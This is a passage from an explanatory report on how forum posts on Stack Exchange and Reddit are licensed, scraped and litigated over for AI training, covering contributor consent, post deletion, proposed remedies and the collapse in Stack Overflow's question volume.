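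Contributors would have to bring any lawsuit themselves, since Creative Commons is not a party to the licences it publishes. Even if they won, the company might keep using their posts under the user agreement.

No court ruling on the tick box could cancel Ana's permission, because under CC BY-SA everyone who receives her answer automatically receives an offer of the licence from her, not from the company. Ticking the box may count as a promise to the company by the downloader, but not by the next person to receive the file.

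Volunteers have continued to share the data dump. *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31 (2025)* is an unofficial copy on the Internet Archive, and another, *Stack Exchange data dump*, runs to 31 March 2026. In the notes to the December copy, the volunteers accuse the company of adding false data to the dumps from June 2025 as a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a file's source, though they had found none in the December file. An AI developer who uses one of these copies has not ticked a box, but has the same duties to Ana as one who downloaded the official file.

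## Can a platform stop AI companies from taking its users' posts?

Stack Exchange's tick box binds only the people who tick it. Reddit has gone further and sued AI companies, although its users own nearly everything on the site. One federal judge sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court, as Reddit wanted, and another let most of its case against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead. Neither judge has found that an AI company broke the law.

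### Suing over other people's posts

In the United States, only the owner of a copyright, or of an exclusive right under it, can sue for infringement. Reddit has a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts. SerpApi relied on this in the motion described in PPC Land's *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's DMCA suit over Google scraping*. In the Anthropic case, Reddit disclaimed any copyright in the data.

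Users could sue, but few have a reason to. American authors generally have to register a work before suing over it. If they register too late, they can't claim the fixed damages that make small cases worth bringing. Someone who wrote a comment for free would then have to prove a financial loss.

A platform company therefore has to complain about something other than copying. These are the main options:

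- **Breach of contract:** The AI company accepted the site's rules and broke them.
- **Trespass to chattels:** It interfered with the platform's physical property, here its servers, and did some harm.
- **Unjust enrichment:** It gained something at the platform's expense and ought to pay for it.
- **Tortious interference with contract:** It knowingly disrupted a contract between the platform and somebody else, such as a promise to users about their privacy.
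- **Unfair competition:** It gained a business advantage through unlawful, unfair or deceptive conduct.
- **Circumvention:** It got round a technical barrier that controls access to copyright works.

Circumvention claims come under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a federal law that lets "any person injured" sue. The other claims come under state law, and federal copyright law can displace them.

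### The "extra element" test

Section 301 of the Copyright Act prevents states from creating their own versions of copyright. Courts ask whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers, as written posts are, and whether the state claim protects a right equivalent to one of copyright's, such as the right to copy or distribute. If the answer to both is yes, federal law "preempts", or overrides, the claim. The claim survives if the platform has to prove an "extra element" that makes the claim different in kind from a complaint about copying.

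Suppose a site's terms limit bots to ten requests a second, and a developer's bot makes a thousand. The site can object to the load even if the bot saves nothing. If the terms only prohibit copying users' posts, a claim for breaking them looks much more like a copyright claim.

Courts disagree about the second kind of contract. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) argues that nearly every federal appeals court with a published opinion on the issue has let contract claims survive, because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. Reddit acknowledges that the Sixth Circuit is stricter.

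Its count of published opinions leaves out an unpublished 2022 Second Circuit ruling about a site much like a forum. Users of Genius transcribe song lyrics, whose copyright belongs to songwriters and publishers. Genius sued Google for breach of contract, claiming that Google's use of the transcriptions violated its terms, and the court held that copyright law displaced the claim. A platform's chances may therefore depend on where it sues.

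### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco in June 2025, bringing all five state-law claims described above. Reddit argues that Anthropic accepted the user agreement's limits on scraping each time its bots visited the site.

In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson said that Reddit had been on its crawler's block list since mid-May. Reddit says its logs record more than 100,000 return visits by Anthropic's bots over the following months. In its complaint, as reported in The Star's *Reddit sues AI startup Anthropic for allegedly using data without permission* (2025), Reddit counts visits in which bots "accessed or tried to access" content, so some may have collected nothing.

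If the logs are right, they contradict what Anthropic told the public, but they are weaker evidence of harm to Reddit's servers. A program using Reddit's free API allowance of 100 requests a minute could make 100,000 requests in about 17 hours. The same number of requests would cost $24 at Reddit's listed price. Reddit replies that it pays delivery networks according to how much data they send, so every visit adds to its costs, and that large-scale scraping can slow the site for other users.

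Reddit has better evidence that Anthropic used its posts. It cites the company's 2021 paper on training with Reddit votes, but the passages it quotes don't show how the researchers got the comments or what later went into the commercial versions of Claude. Reddit also cites Claude's statement that it was trained on Reddit data, which is poor evidence because a chatbot can't reliably report what was in its training data.

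Reddit's privacy claim is about deleted posts. Its licensees must remove them, and a system called the Compliance API notifies licensees of each deletion. Anthropic has no licence, so Reddit argues that the company prevents it from keeping its promises to users, some of whom may regret posts about private matters.

### Anthropic's answer and the March 2026 order

Anthropic told a federal court that Reddit had made a "quintessential" copyright claim but had pleaded it as contract and tort because it didn't own the posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025). If that is right, Reddit is trying to enforce rights that belong to its users. Suing for breach of contract would also deprive Anthropic of the fair use defence it could raise against those users, because fair use is a defence to copyright claims, not contract claims.

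In July 2025 Anthropic moved the case to federal court, where copyright claims belong. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic argued copyright law displaced the claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment and interference, and parts of the unfair competition claim. Anthropic accepted that copyright law did not displace the trespass claim. Mediation on 1 August failed, and Reddit asked the judge to send the case back to state court.

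Anthropic also disputes that it had a contract with Reddit. At a hearing in March 2026, its lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain", Rijo reports. American courts usually want evidence that a visitor knew about a site's terms and agreed to them, which is harder to show for a bot than for someone who clicks a button. But Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that Reddit's terms allow bots on the site and prohibit scraping.

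Judge Trina Thompson ruled for Reddit later that month. She found that the posts were the kind of work copyright covers, but that every claim included an element that a copyright claim lacks. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) sets out her reasons. The user agreement restricted how visitors could reach the site and protected its servers, which copyright does not do. The unjust enrichment and trespass claims involved bypassing technical safeguards, and the interference claim concerned users' privacy. The unfair competition claim included Reddit's allegation that Anthropic publicly said it obeyed robots.txt while ignoring the file on Reddit.

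Thompson was deciding where the case belonged, and she had to resolve any doubt in favour of the state court. She wrote that the two companies "are contractually bound" by the user agreement and that Reddit had met its burden of proof on interference, but she based those statements on Reddit's allegations. Anthropic had still not had to answer the allegations on the merits when Rijo wrote in late September 2026. The state court will have to decide for itself whether there was a contract, whether Anthropic broke it and what any breach cost Reddit.

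### Why X lost a similar case

Anthropic can still argue that copyright law displaces state-law claims over the copying of posts. That argument helped defeat X, formerly Twitter, which brought breach of contract, trespass and other state-law claims against Bright Data, a company that collects public web pages and sells the data. Judge William Alsup dismissed the case in May 2024. He held that copyright law displaced X's claims about copying and selling posts, and that X had not adequately alleged that the scraping harmed its servers.

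Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would conflict with the purposes of federal copyright law, and his reasoning did not depend on the extra element test. X's users owned their posts and X held only a non-exclusive licence, yet X wanted to decide who could copy the posts and how much to charge them. Alsup thought this would create a private copyright system. X could block copying that the posts' owners would welcome or that fair use would allow, and could restrict facts that copyright leaves free for everyone.

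In November 2024 he let X revive part of the case with more detailed allegations about the strain on its servers. His view of the copying claims does not bind other judges, but it is a serious problem for any platform that licenses its users' posts.

Alsup's ruling did not keep Reddit's own case in federal court because, as Reddit's brief explains, the ruling was about "ordinary" preemption, not "complete" preemption. Under complete preemption, a court treats a state claim as federal from the start, so the defendant can move the case to federal court. Ordinary preemption is a defence that a defendant can also raise in state court, so Thompson's order doesn't prevent Anthropic from raising the same defence in San Francisco.

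Reddit has a better answer than X had because of its promises about deletion, since copyright does not require anyone to delete a post when its author changes their mind. Its claim for lost licensing revenue is more vulnerable, because if Anthropic has to pay what a licence would have cost, Reddit will in effect be charging for permission to copy posts that belong to its users.

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

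Contract law was less useful to Reddit in its New York case, because the scrapers had taken the posts from Google's search results, which show short extracts from Reddit threads. Google's SearchGuard system uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to keep automated programs away from those results. Reddit alleges that SerpApi sells a tool that disguises a program as an ordinary visitor, and that Perplexity used the tool to collect extracts for its answers.

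The alleged scale is much larger than in the Anthropic case. Reddit says that in two weeks of July 2025, the scraping companies SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy collected almost three billion pages of search results containing Reddit material. Reddit also alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as often after Reddit told it to stop.

Reddit also published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and Perplexity was showing its contents within hours, according to Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025). If Reddit blocked every other route, the post must have reached Perplexity through Google, but the test does not show who collected it.

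Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply that buying scraped data is not circumvention and that too many steps separated it from any wrongdoing. SerpApi argued that only copyright owners could use this part of the DMCA, and that short extracts had no copyright protection. Both companies argued that SearchGuard did not control access to text that anyone could read in a browser.

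On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected most of these arguments. At this stage he had to assume Reddit's factual allegations were true.

| Reddit's claim | Did it survive? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round an access barrier (SerpApi and Perplexity) | Yes | SearchGuard admits people and keeps automated programs out |
| Supplying a tool to get round an access barrier (SerpApi) | Yes | SerpApi did not dispute that its tool met the law's test of design or marketing |
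| Supplying a tool to get round a barrier against copying (SerpApi) | No | SearchGuard does not control what people do with text once they reach it |
| Civil conspiracy | Yes | An agreement to get round the barrier goes beyond copying |
| Unjust enrichment | No | Copyright law displaces it |
| Unfair competition | No | Copyright law displaces it |

Loeb & Loeb report that Judge Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a front door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. Perplexity could be directly liable because, according to Reddit, it set up and ran the searches itself. The judge also thought it plausible that some extracts were original enough for copyright, since the rule against protecting short phrases applies to names and slogans, not to passages of several sentences.

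The judge let Reddit sue for several kinds of harm, including harm to its copyright in the posts it had written itself. Reddit had also plausibly lost licence fees, because Perplexity had no reason to pay for posts it could get through SerpApi. He also accepted that scraping could damage Reddit's reputation by undermining the delete button, which helps people talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility.

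MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace for copyrighted works that the DMCA was meant to promote. The description is odd for a site whose writers are unpaid, but it shows how readily he accepted that the law protects platforms as well as authors.

### Who gave Google permission to lock the door?

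The barrier has to operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google doesn't own the posts either. If Ana had posted her explanation on Reddit, the user agreement would give Reddit a licence to use it, and Reddit's contract with Google would require Google to protect it from unauthorised access, though Ana would probably never have heard of SearchGuard.

Reddit (2026) argued that copyright owners do not need to help design or run a barrier to access. Engelmayer agreed that broad permission to control access was enough, and found that permission in the user agreement and the contract with Google.

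A California judge had just ruled in Google's own case against SerpApi that Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the people whose work appeared in Google's results, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Engelmayer distinguished that case because Reddit had described specific contract terms, while Google had said little more than that it had licences.

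Google then amended its complaint. In August, SerpApi (2026) asked the judge to dismiss that version too, arguing that Google still had not disclosed or quoted its agreements. The court set a hearing for 29 September. Authority is a weak point for any platform that relies on another company's barrier, but a clearer contract can partly fix it.

A circumvention claim also requires a barrier that actually blocks access. In December 2025, a New York court rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's circumvention claim against OpenAI, which relied on robots.txt. Reddit's claim could survive because SearchGuard, unlike robots.txt, blocks programs that fail its tests.

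Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein also held that copyright law displaced the unjust enrichment claim in the Ziff Davis case. Two New York judges have thus rejected the kind of claim that Thompson allowed in California. The rulings differ partly because Reddit says it had a contract with Anthropic and bases its unjust enrichment claim partly on the breach. Thompson was also deciding only whether Reddit's case belonged in federal court.

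The New York case has not reached trial. In the autumn of 2026, the parties were arguing over Perplexity's choice of lawyers. Perplexity gave up trying to use Proskauer Rose after Reddit objected that the firm had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

### Mumsnet's claim in Britain

In Britain, a forum can also claim infringement of its database right. Mumsnet, a forum used mainly by parents, made this claim when it announced legal action against OpenAI in July 2024 over the scraping of its site, which held more than six billion words. It also alleged copyright infringement and breach of its terms of use. Its founder, Justine Roberts, said that OpenAI had shown interest in a licence but then lost interest.

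The database right suits a forum well because it doesn't depend on who wrote the posts. A company that has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting material can object when someone extracts a substantial part of it. The United States has no equivalent, which is one reason Reddit has to base its cases on breach of contract, use of its servers and circumvention of barriers.

Where the training took place may be a larger problem for Mumsnet. The High Court gave its first full judgment on generative AI and copyright in November 2025, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, before Mumsnet's claim had reached judgment. During the trial, Getty had dropped its complaint about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures. Mumsnet would have to show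 that OpenAI did something in Britain that British law forbids, even if the training took place in America.

### Do these lawsuits close the open web?

Techdirt founder Mike Masnick thinks Reddit's New York case is dangerous even for people who like Reddit and dislike AI. In *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), he argues that the web has always depended on people building services on top of other people's sites. Perplexity found public posts through a search engine and linked to them, much as a search engine would. He accepts that heavy scraping can burden a site, but says sites often have technical ways to deal with it.

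Masnick (2026) returned to the subject in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, when the judge dismissed Google's case. He noted that Google had built its own business on scraping, and warned that companies were trying to charge AI developers for access, "but the rest of us get locked out along the way". Engelmayer ruled for Reddit four days later.

That ruling makes the warning more pressing, because SearchGuard treats a historian's program much like Perplexity's. American appeals courts disagree about whether getting around an access barrier is illegal when it has no connection to copyright infringement. Engelmayer did not decide the question because he thought Reddit had alleged a connection. If courts decide that no connection is necessary, a researcher could break the law by getting past a CAPTCHA to collect posts for a use that copyright law permits.

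Reddit says it supports an open internet too. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wants AI companies to face "clear limitations" on how they use what they scrape, according to NDTV's *Reddit Sues AI Startup Anthropic For 'Stealing' Data*. A spokesperson quoted by PYMNTS said scraping without permission turns the internet's openness "against itself". On this view, a forum that has to give away all its content loses money it could spend on servers and staff, and people stop confiding in it if they can't withdraw what they wrote.

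The financial argument is weaker for Reddit, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, than for a small forum that might depend much more on licensing. Masnick's comparison with search engines is also weak, because readers who get a full answer from Perplexity may never follow the link. Reddit already makes this complaint about Google, even though Google pays Reddit.

Protecting users' ability to delete their posts is a better reason to limit scraping. A scraper can keep showing someone's account of an addiction long after they have removed it. A rule that everyone who collects posts must honour deletions would protect users without letting Reddit decide who may collect posts. If Reddit wins its lawsuits, it will make that decision, and it won't have to offer an archive or a new search engine the terms it gave Google.

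## Did contributors consent, and how could they have a say?

On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow and OpenAI announced a partnership that gave OpenAI structured access to the site's 59 million questions and answers. Some contributors protested by deleting or overwriting their answers. Moderators restored the posts and suspended the people who had changed them. Stack Overflow had legal permission to keep the answers online, but the protesters said nobody had asked them about AI training.

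### The deletion protest

OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024) described two uses for the posts: improving OpenAI's models and showing knowledge from the site in ChatGPT, with attribution. Stack Overflow advertises OverflowAPI, the product OpenAI subscribed to, as a way to "train and fine-tune large language models". One contributor had hoped that the deal covered only search results with links, which would have made the dispute a minor one.

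Greenhalgh, in *Stack Exchange and digital labor*, describes spending a few minutes following advice from an angry Mastodon post to delete everything and close the accounts. Ben, a designer at Epic Games, replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. Moderators restored the answers within an hour and suspended him for seven days, according to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal*. A moderator elsewhere in the network wrote that staff had told them to suspend people for 30 days for a first offence, without a warning.

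Far more people disapproved of the deal than damaged their own posts. Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*, but most of those users only read the site and have no answers to delete. Votes on the company's announcement to contributors are a better measure of disapproval. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the announcement ended with a net score of −1,065, so at least 1,065 people voted against it, although only 38% of active users have enough reputation to cast such a vote.

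The company restored the posts on the grounds that they were no longer just one person's work. An email to one protester said that posts "become part of the collective efforts of others", but ITPro reported in *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* that it could not confirm the company had sent it. The argument fits how the site works. Somebody else added the Python versions to Ana's answer, and forty people voted for it. If she replaced it with a protest message, she would also erase the editor's work, and programmers who needed the code later would lose it.

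The protesters answered that they had no other way to refuse. Some thought the terms they had accepted should be reopened if the company changed what it did with their posts. The volunteers who run OpenAI's developer forum supported them in *Solidarity Protest For the Stack Overflow community*, opposing unfair bans on longstanding contributors and asking OpenAI to explain how it used and credited their posts.

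Deleting answers was a poor way to keep them from OpenAI, which had probably copied many of them already. A contributor made this point in *Timeline for Our Partnership with OpenAI*, citing the Stack Overflow pages in Common Crawl. A moderator, rene, replied that past copying was a matter between authors and OpenAI, but the deal would at least bring in money for future use of the content, which could pay for better features. The company did not commit to an amount.

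### What counts as consent?

The company relied on legal permission. Contributors had accepted a user agreement and a licence, and those documents determine which uses are lawful.

Informed consent, a standard familiar from medical research, requires that a person understand the particular use and be able to refuse it without being penalised. Reasonable expectation is a less strict standard, which is met if a sensible person posting on the site at the time would have expected this use or something similar.

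Researchers sometimes seek informed consent even when they already have permission. *FicSim* (2025) describes a dataset of long stories from Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site that explicitly allows academics to collect information about its stories. The researchers still wrote to each author, explained the project and offered ways to withdraw. They also promised not to train models on the stories. Doing the same for 59 million posts would be far harder, because many of their authors have stopped using the site or changed their email addresses.

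People who think the licence is enough can argue that an open licence exists so that nobody has to ask permission. In Creative Commons' *Case Studies/StackOverflow.com*, the site's co-founder Jeff Atwood describes choosing such a licence as giving up some copyright "so that other people can remix, reuse, benefit". Contributors did not foresee AI training, but they also did not foresee offline copies for prisoners, which few would want to cancel. If every new use needed new consent, an answer could not be put to new uses once its author died or lost interest.

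The reply is that contributors gave this permission in exchange for credit. In 2009 Stack Overflow told anyone who republished its content to name the author of every question and answer and link each name to that person's profile. Stack Overflow's *Defending Attribution Required* (2010) repeated the rules and noted that every page linked to them. OpenAI's announcement, by contrast, promised attribution to "the Stack Overflow community". A link to the site brings Stack Overflow visitors, but it does little for Ana's reputation unless it leads to her answer.

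Contributors also expected human readers, who might vote for an answer, correct it or one day answer somebody else's question. People who get answers from a chatbot instead of the site have less reason to do any of this. Atwood did not think the licence had settled the matter. According to jlericson, Atwood called Creative Commons "part of our contract with the community" in June 2023, but added that the organisation needed to address AI in an updated licence.

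### An answer from 2012

Suppose Ana also answered a question in 2012, with three paragraphs on how Python compares two lists. The answer is licensed under CC BY-SA 3.0, so an AI developer has legal permission to copy it.

Ana did not give informed consent to AI training. She could easily have known that strangers might copy the entire site. That January, Willison (2012) wrote in *Is there an open-content alternative to Quora?* that Stack Overflow used an open licence and let people download the full database. But she could not have known that chatbots would answer programmers' questions without sending them to her page, and nobody gave her a chance to refuse when they arrived.

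A contributor's reasonable expectations are harder to judge. In 2012 Stack Overflow ran a public machine-learning contest to predict which questions moderators and other users would close. A contributor who followed the site's news would have known that people trained programs on posts, but she would not have expected a program to repeat her explanation without her name or to compete with the site.

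On this view, how developers use the model matters more than the training. Travis J, one of the deal's critics, took a similar position in the 2024 discussion, calling training "rather benign" so long as nobody uses the model to generate text. He argued that the harm comes when a model reproduces an author's words without credit. This is a reasonable reading of what Ana gave up in 2012, because she had already agreed that companies could profit from her answer, though it would not satisfy someone who objects to helping a particular company at all.

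When Ana writes an answer in 2025, she knows about the licensing deals, so she cannot say that AI training took her by surprise. But she still has no way to answer questions on the site while refusing to let her answers be used for training. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes a volunteer moderator, Sabrina, who knew that AI developers used her work and said that continuing that work should not count as consent. The paper calls people in her position "reluctant data contributors", whose only recourse is often to stop taking part.

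Sarah Gilbert, a Cornell researcher who helps moderate AskHistorians, told the Associated Press in 2024 that the vast majority of people had "no idea that their data is being used".

### What contributors say they want

Most of the evidence comes from people who chose to speak up. Scholtz and colleagues studied reactions to four Stack Overflow announcements: the partnerships with Google and OpenAI, an integration with ChatGPT and the 2025 developer survey. They found 328 related posts and closely analysed 81 of them, all by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, which about 9% of active users have.

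The researchers sorted the complaints into five themes. Reactions were 98% negative on attribution, 99% on compensation and 84% on autonomy, which included consent and the lack of an opt-out. They were also negative on trust and on whether the company represented contributors' views. In one popular comment (net score 314), a user asked what contributors got for "curating a multi-billion dollar corporation's data set". Another user supported paying the authors (104), and a third said they felt "violated, cheated upon, betrayed, and exploited" (460).

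These percentages exclude neutral reactions, and people who were content with the deals had less reason to write. Someone who commented negatively about compensation might have been demanding money for authors or only objecting that the company was making money. The figures therefore don't show that 99% of contributors want to be paid. The study is better evidence of what experienced contributors objected to than of how many objected.

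Wu and colleagues found that many of the 2023 strikers, by contrast, accepted charges for commercial use but opposed closing the archive. Stack Overflow (2009) had described the data dump at its launch as returning a favour to people who had "selflessly provided all this content". Closing the archive took back something the company had given contributors, which charging an AI developer did not necessarily do.

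The two studies are compatible. The strike took place before the company announced any deals with AI developers, so strikers could accept the idea of charging for commercial use without knowing the terms. A person could also support such charges but object to a contract that promised no individual credit and that contributors had no part in negotiating.

Support for crediting contributors extends beyond the people who protested. More than 65,000 people took Stack Overflow's 2024 developer survey, and 65% of those who answered a question on AI ethics were concerned about missing or incorrect attribution, while 79% were concerned about misinformation. Many of these developers only read the site, and the question did not cover whether they wanted payment or a right to refuse.

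The clearest figure on refusal comes from a 2023 Authors Guild survey of professional writers, cited in *FicSim*, which found that 96% opposed the use of their work for AI training without explicit consent. This probably overstates opposition among forum contributors, because authors who sell books have more to lose than people who answer questions for free, and most book authors never chose an open licence.

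Some of these wishes conflict. If anybody can download the archive, AI developers can too. A contributor who wants to share posts with researchers and offline libraries but not with AI developers needs a rule that distinguishes between uses, since deleting posts or closing the archive affects all of them.

### Can contributors withdraw their posts?

On Stack Exchange, contributors can delete some of their posts, but not an answer that the asker has accepted. Closing an account removes the author's name from its answers but leaves them up, as a moderator explained in *Timeline for How can I delete my account?*. Contributors can also ask the company to detach their name from a single post, but they lose the reputation they earned from it, and earlier data dumps still show who wrote it. Contributors who want to be dissociated from AI training therefore have to give up credit for their answers,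 while the text remains available.

Reddit users can delete any of their posts and comments, but they must do so before closing their accounts, or the text stays up without their username. ABC News reported in 2024 that Reddit had not tried to punish users who protested, and that punishment would be difficult because volunteer moderators have so much say over their forums.

Some Stack Overflow protesters cited European law. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent an organisation relied on. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. It covers information about an identifiable person, so it is much more useful for some posts than for others.

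If Ana asks for erasure, Stack Exchange can remove her name and the link to her profile. The remaining text explains Python and reveals nothing about her. A Reddit user, however, might have described a divorce, an illness and the town where they live. Friends could recognise that person without a username, so the text itself would have to be deleted. Dr_Jeff, in *You cannot delete your contributions, but it makes sense for this service*, quotes Stack Overflow's terms, which make a similar distinction. Under those terms, public posts remain public "in perpetuity", but the company can help users remove personal data.

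Other people may have copied the post by then. European law requires an organisation that published the data to take reasonable steps to tell others using it about the erasure request. Reddit can notify its licensees automatically, but nobody can notify everyone who downloaded an old data dump. An AI developer may have used one of those copies.

Removing a post from a trained model is harder still. Training on Ana's answer slightly changed a very large number of parameters, which training on other documents also changed, so there is no separate file of her answer for an engineer to delete. The only certain way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that need less computation and adjust an existing model to behave as though it had never been trained on the text. But it is difficult to show that nothing remains, and the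 adjustment can damage related knowledge. A filter can stop a chatbot from printing Ana's paragraphs, but it leaves the model unchanged.

Stack Overflow nevertheless requires partners to retrain their models if they lose access to the posts. This lets the company withdraw posts, a power it tells contributors they have given up. A contract can include this term because the developer knows about it before training and can keep earlier models or plan for the cost of retraining. Contributors acting individually have no comparable agreement.

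Regulators have more power than individual contributors. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that they could order a developer to erase unlawfully used data and, in some cases, the model. In July 2024 Brazil's regulator banned Meta from training AI on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) for disobeying. It lifted the ban the following month, after Meta agreed to notify users and let them object. Such decisions can lead companies to notify people and let them refuse, but they protect personal data, so they would do little to protect Ana's explanation of Python.

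### Who decides, and who gets paid?

Companies, non-profit groups and researchers have proposed ways to give people more control over future use of their posts. The proposals differ in who decides, who receives any money and whether AI developers have to comply.

| Remedy | Who decides | Who is paid | Does it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution terms in licensing deals | Platform company and AI developer | Platform company | Yes, by contract |
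| Really Simple Licensing | Website owner | Website owner | Only if they accept the terms or a court enforces them |
| Payment per crawl | Website owner | Website owner | It blocks programs it can identify |
| CC signals | Whoever manages the collection | Possibly the manager or other open projects | Not by itself |
| Bluesky's user preferences | Each user | Nobody | No |
| Binding community vote | Contributors | Whoever they choose | Only those who need the platform company's agreement |
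| Non-profit forum | The organisation and its members | Usually nobody | No more than on any other site |

The most enforceable remedies give control to platform companies. For example, an attribution clause in a licensing deal binds OpenAI, but a contributor like Ana did not sign the contract and probably could not enforce it. The clause also works best for forum answers that ChatGPT looks up, because ChatGPT can link to them.

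Really Simple Licensing, which launched in September 2025 with Reddit among its backers, lets a site publish its terms in a form that programs can read. A site can allow free use, require credit, or charge for each visit or each time a model uses its content in an answer. Two months earlier, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began testing a system in which a site sets a price per crawl, and an AI developer's program receives the page only if the developer agrees to pay. Programs disguised as ordinary visitors may still get through.

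A charge per crawl, like Reddit's charge per request, may bring in little from model training. At a tenth of a cent per page, copying 59 million pages once would cost $59,000. The charge is better suited to chatbots that look up pages repeatedly, since their operators would pay for each visit. In either case, the website owner receives the money and doesn't have to share it with the people who wrote the posts.

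If Reddit divided the $60 million a year it gets from Google equally among its 130 million daily users, each would receive about 46 cents a year. The same money might achieve more if it funded moderation tools or went to the most active contributors. Someone would still have to decide how to divide it, so even a dispute about pay involves the question of who has a say.

CC signals and Bluesky's preferences are ways to state wishes. Creative Commons proposed the signals in 2025 for collections of content. They can be used to ask AI developers to give credit, support the collection, support open projects more widely or make their own systems open. The proposal included no signal for refusing AI training. On a forum, the company that runs the site would probably choose the signal, so Ana would again depend on the company.

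In March 2025, the social network Bluesky proposed a setting that would let each user refuse AI training while still allowing archives to preserve their posts, the distinction many Stack Exchange strikers wanted. Like robots.txt, the setting would signal the user's preference to programs without blocking them. It would be most useful if a law or contract required developers to respect it.

Contributors could also decide together whether to license their content. Wu and colleagues draw on research arguing that a community has an effective voice only if its decisions bind the platform company. Stack Exchange's 2023 settlement let moderators vote to reverse some company decisions, but it did not cover licensing. A stronger rule in the user agreement could require the company to publish the terms of any data deal and win a contributor vote before signing.

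A contributor vote on selling forum content to an AI developer would not be the same as individual consent, because a majority could approve a deal that included the answers of people who voted against it. The rules would also have to say whether someone who wrote hundreds of answers in 2012 and then left could vote alongside people who joined last month. Letting people who lose the vote opt out could protect them, but the more people opted out, the less content the company would have to sell.

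A project can ask for consent before it collects new material. Scholtz and colleagues point to Mozilla's Common Voice, where volunteers record speech for training language technology. The volunteers know the purpose before they contribute, and they can opt out. A forum could offer a similar choice each time somebody posts, but this would not settle what to do with older answers, which developers already have.

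### Moving to a non-profit forum

Contributors who no longer trust a platform company can move to a site that serves its members. Codidact is a question-and-answer network similar to Stack Exchange, run by a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses with a public purpose. It grew out of the 2019 dispute over the removal of a Stack Exchange moderator. Some people used both networks for years and left Stack Exchange only after the 2023 strike. They added "moved to Codidact" to their Stack Exchange usernames.

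The open licence made it easier for contributors to leave Stack Exchange. Codidact's writing and outdoors communities began with posts imported from Stack Exchange, according to *License CC BY-SA 3.0 only available on Writing and Outdoors*. Their founders could copy the posts without the company's permission, just as an AI developer can. A licence that gave the company a veto over AI training might also have let it stop contributors from taking their work elsewhere.

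Codidact's members have more influence over the site than over AI developers. Members discuss improvements in meetings and on Discord, but AI developers can ignore the site's robots.txt file. Codidact also depends on volunteers in different time zones. One contributor told Wu and colleagues that a job and communication problems had kept them from finishing a development task, and called the site's interface "quite outdated".

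Moving the people is harder than moving the posts. People with programming questions want to ask where many experts will see them, and experts prefer to answer where there are many questions, so a small site has trouble attracting either group without the other. When only part of a community leaves, both sites have fewer people to answer. A former moderator who helped set up a new site told the researchers, "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." Another contributor praised Codidact but stayed on Stack Exchange because there was "really nowhere else" with people answering questions to the same standard.

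## Are people writing less in public forums, and why?

Some contributors left Stack Exchange for Codidact, but many more people have stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. The site received 969 new questions in September 2026, 99% fewer than in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI is probably the main cause, because people can now ask a chatbot in private. But the site had already been shrinking for eight years when ChatGPT came out, and nobody seems to have measured how much the strike and the licensing deals added to the decline. Reddit's users staged a larger protest, yet there has been no comparable fall on Reddit.

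### From 207,169 questions a month to 969

Anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the results of a query on data up to 24 October 2026:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released on the 30th) | 109,120 |
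| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions asked each month fell by 47% between March 2014 and November 2022, or about 7% a year. It then fell by 99% in under four years, or about 71% a year. At the earlier rate, people would have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The fall may now be levelling off. The site had 808 questions in the first 24 days of October, which puts it on pace for about 1,040 that month.

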